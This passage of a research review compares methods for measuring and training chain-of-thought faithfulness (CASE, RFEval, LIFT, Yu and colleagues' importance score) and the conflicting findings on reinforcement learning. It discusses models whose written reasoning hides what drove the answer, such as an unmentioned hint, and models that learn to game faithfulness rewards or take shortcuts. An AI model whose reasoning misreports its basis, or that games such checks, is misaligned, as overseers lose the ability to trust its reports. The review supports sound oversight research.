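In the last three, the model learns only to produce the answer, not the reasoning. When the trained model is in use, a mask stops it from reading the question directly while it writes its answer. It can still read its reasoning and any answer options. For true-or-false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question, because the model has to identify the claim it is judging.

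The researchers combined four tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

score = (FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE))^(1/4)

- FT is the share of answers that change in Lanham and colleagues' filler test, with dots in place of the reasoning.
- EA is the score from their truncation test.
- CIE is the share of answers that change when the reasoning supports a different answer.
- CDE is the share that change when the question changes but the reasoning does not, so a low value is better.

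For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard science questions, this gives CASE a score of (0.624 × 0.292 × 0.984 × 0.992)^(1/4) = 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the original model. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE scored 37% higher on average than the best alternative for each combination of model and benchmark. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, against 74.8% for the most accurate alternative for each combination, though some alternative was more accurate than CASE in seven of the 12 combinations.

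The mask produced most of the gain. On the same science questions, training alone raised Llama's score from 0.30 to 0.32, the mask alone to 0.63, and both together to 0.65. Some of this gain comes from how the tests work, because when the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little left to base its answer on, so the answer will often change.

The combined score also gives an odd result. In another version, the researchers deleted the question before the model answered, leaving only its written reasoning and the options. Its answers could hardly have depended more on that reasoning, yet its combined score on easier science questions was 0.37, compared with 0.65 for the mask.

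The mask also leaves a way for a hint to reach the answer without appearing in the text. The model writes its reasoning while it can see the question, so its internal representation of the reasoning can carry information that the words do not, as the CASE paper acknowledges.

### The conflict over reinforcement learning

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. *RFEval* finds that this makes their reasoning less faithful, but Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithful reasoning comes from reinforcement learning.

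RFEval inserts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. If the argument contains the error 12 × 15 = 190 and the model answers 180 without mentioning the mistake, its answer contradicts its reasoning, and the response is unfaithful. To count as faithful, a model must be consistent both with and without the inserted argument, and the argument must change either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. Across 12 open models and seven tasks, 49.7% of cases failed, mostly because the model was inconsistent after the insertion.

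The researchers also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. Supervised training here means imitating written solutions.

| Version | MiMo: faithful | Olmo 3: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

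Reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. It made almost no difference when applied directly to MiMo's base model. The researchers suggest that imitation rewards text that is coherent throughout, whereas the usual reinforcement learning rewards cover only the layout and the final answer, so they don't penalize a model for silently correcting an error.

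Basu and Chakraborty's evidence comes from comparing different models, which also differ in size, data and developer. Their classification of these models has several problems:

- The two models they call DeepSeek-R1 are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions, without reinforcement learning of their own.
- They put GPT-OSS-120B among the general-purpose models, although OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, and its step necessity was very low.
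- They classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained this way because of how it behaved in their tests, while noting that its developer had not disclosed the training. This makes the argument circular.

That leaves o4-mini, whose results on film reviews probably include many unreadable answers. The measurements themselves conflict less than the conclusions. Three models appear in both studies, and GPT-OSS-120B comes last in both:

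| Model | Step necessity, reviews | Step necessity, maths | RFEval, maths | RFEval, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 32.6% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% | 31.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 27.5% |

The large gap between the two mathematics columns shows that the result depends heavily on the test. Removing a step may leave a model unable to finish the calculation, whereas a model given a wrong step can notice and correct it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites a finding that models follow a corrupted step less after training for reasoning, so some of the fall on RFEval could reflect better error correction. RFEval counts a model as unfaithful even if it openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

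Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a better-controlled test. They measured the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after reinforcement learning on each of 40 tasks. They cut its reasoning off after every token and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning:

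importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens, pₖ is the probability after the first k of them, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the model is sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, the importance is close to zero.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only on those where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. In geometry, the model learned to write out real calculations. On a task that involved rearranging a matrix, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning, which worked about as well or better on the tasks where importance ended up low. Reinforcement learning apparently strengthens the link between reasoning and answer when a task requires written work, and can weaken it when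 the model can learn a shortcut.

Yu and colleagues also found that importance rose during reinforcement learning if they first gave the model a small amount of supervised training on good solutions. RFEval's scores fell after the same sequence of supervised training and reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because a model can need its own reasoning to reach an answer and still not follow an error that someone else has inserted. The evidence does not support Basu and Chakraborty's general claim. They themselves cite RFEval's result as a reason to reward more than correct answers.

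### Sensitivity to edits and honest reporting

A model trained on a faithfulness score may learn to pass the test instead of reporting its reasoning honestly. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting a step changes its answer. Suppose the steps are numbered, and the model learns to change its answer whenever a number is missing. Nearly every step would then count as necessary, but the reasoning would be no more likely to mention a professor's hint that influenced the answer. In a small trial on 200 mathematics problems, their method earned a higher average reward than the methods they compared it with, but they did not measure how often deleting a step changed the answer after training.

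LIFT is open to the same objection. A careful reasoner would ignore an irrelevant fact in the middle of a calculation, so a higher score can mean that the model is easier to distract. The low accuracy of the version trained without answers fits this explanation. But LIFT also raised scores on a test that cuts the reasoning short. That test contains no irrelevant facts and the training did not reward it, so the models had learned more than a reaction to one kind of edit. Swaroop and colleagues still warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

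A model that depends on its written reasoning may also be easier to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty showed 11 models their own reasoning with a wrong answer attached and asked whether they agreed. Models that scored higher on necessity and sufficiency combined tended to agree more often, but with so few models the correlation (0.53, p = 0.09) could be due to chance.

Attempts to put faithfulness into the reward have had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that read both images and text got credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it. The training collapsed into shortcuts. Yu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded importance and how well another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both rose without a loss of accuracy, but these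 were the same properties they had rewarded. Even rewarding a model for following edits may not teach it to follow new ones, as with the model that Somov and colleagues trained on edited checklists.

A stronger test would train a model on edits and then check whether it mentions hints, which it was not rewarded for doing in training. No measure in LIFT or CASE does this. CASE trains a model to keep the answer its reasoning supports when a professor favours another, but does not train it to mention the professor.
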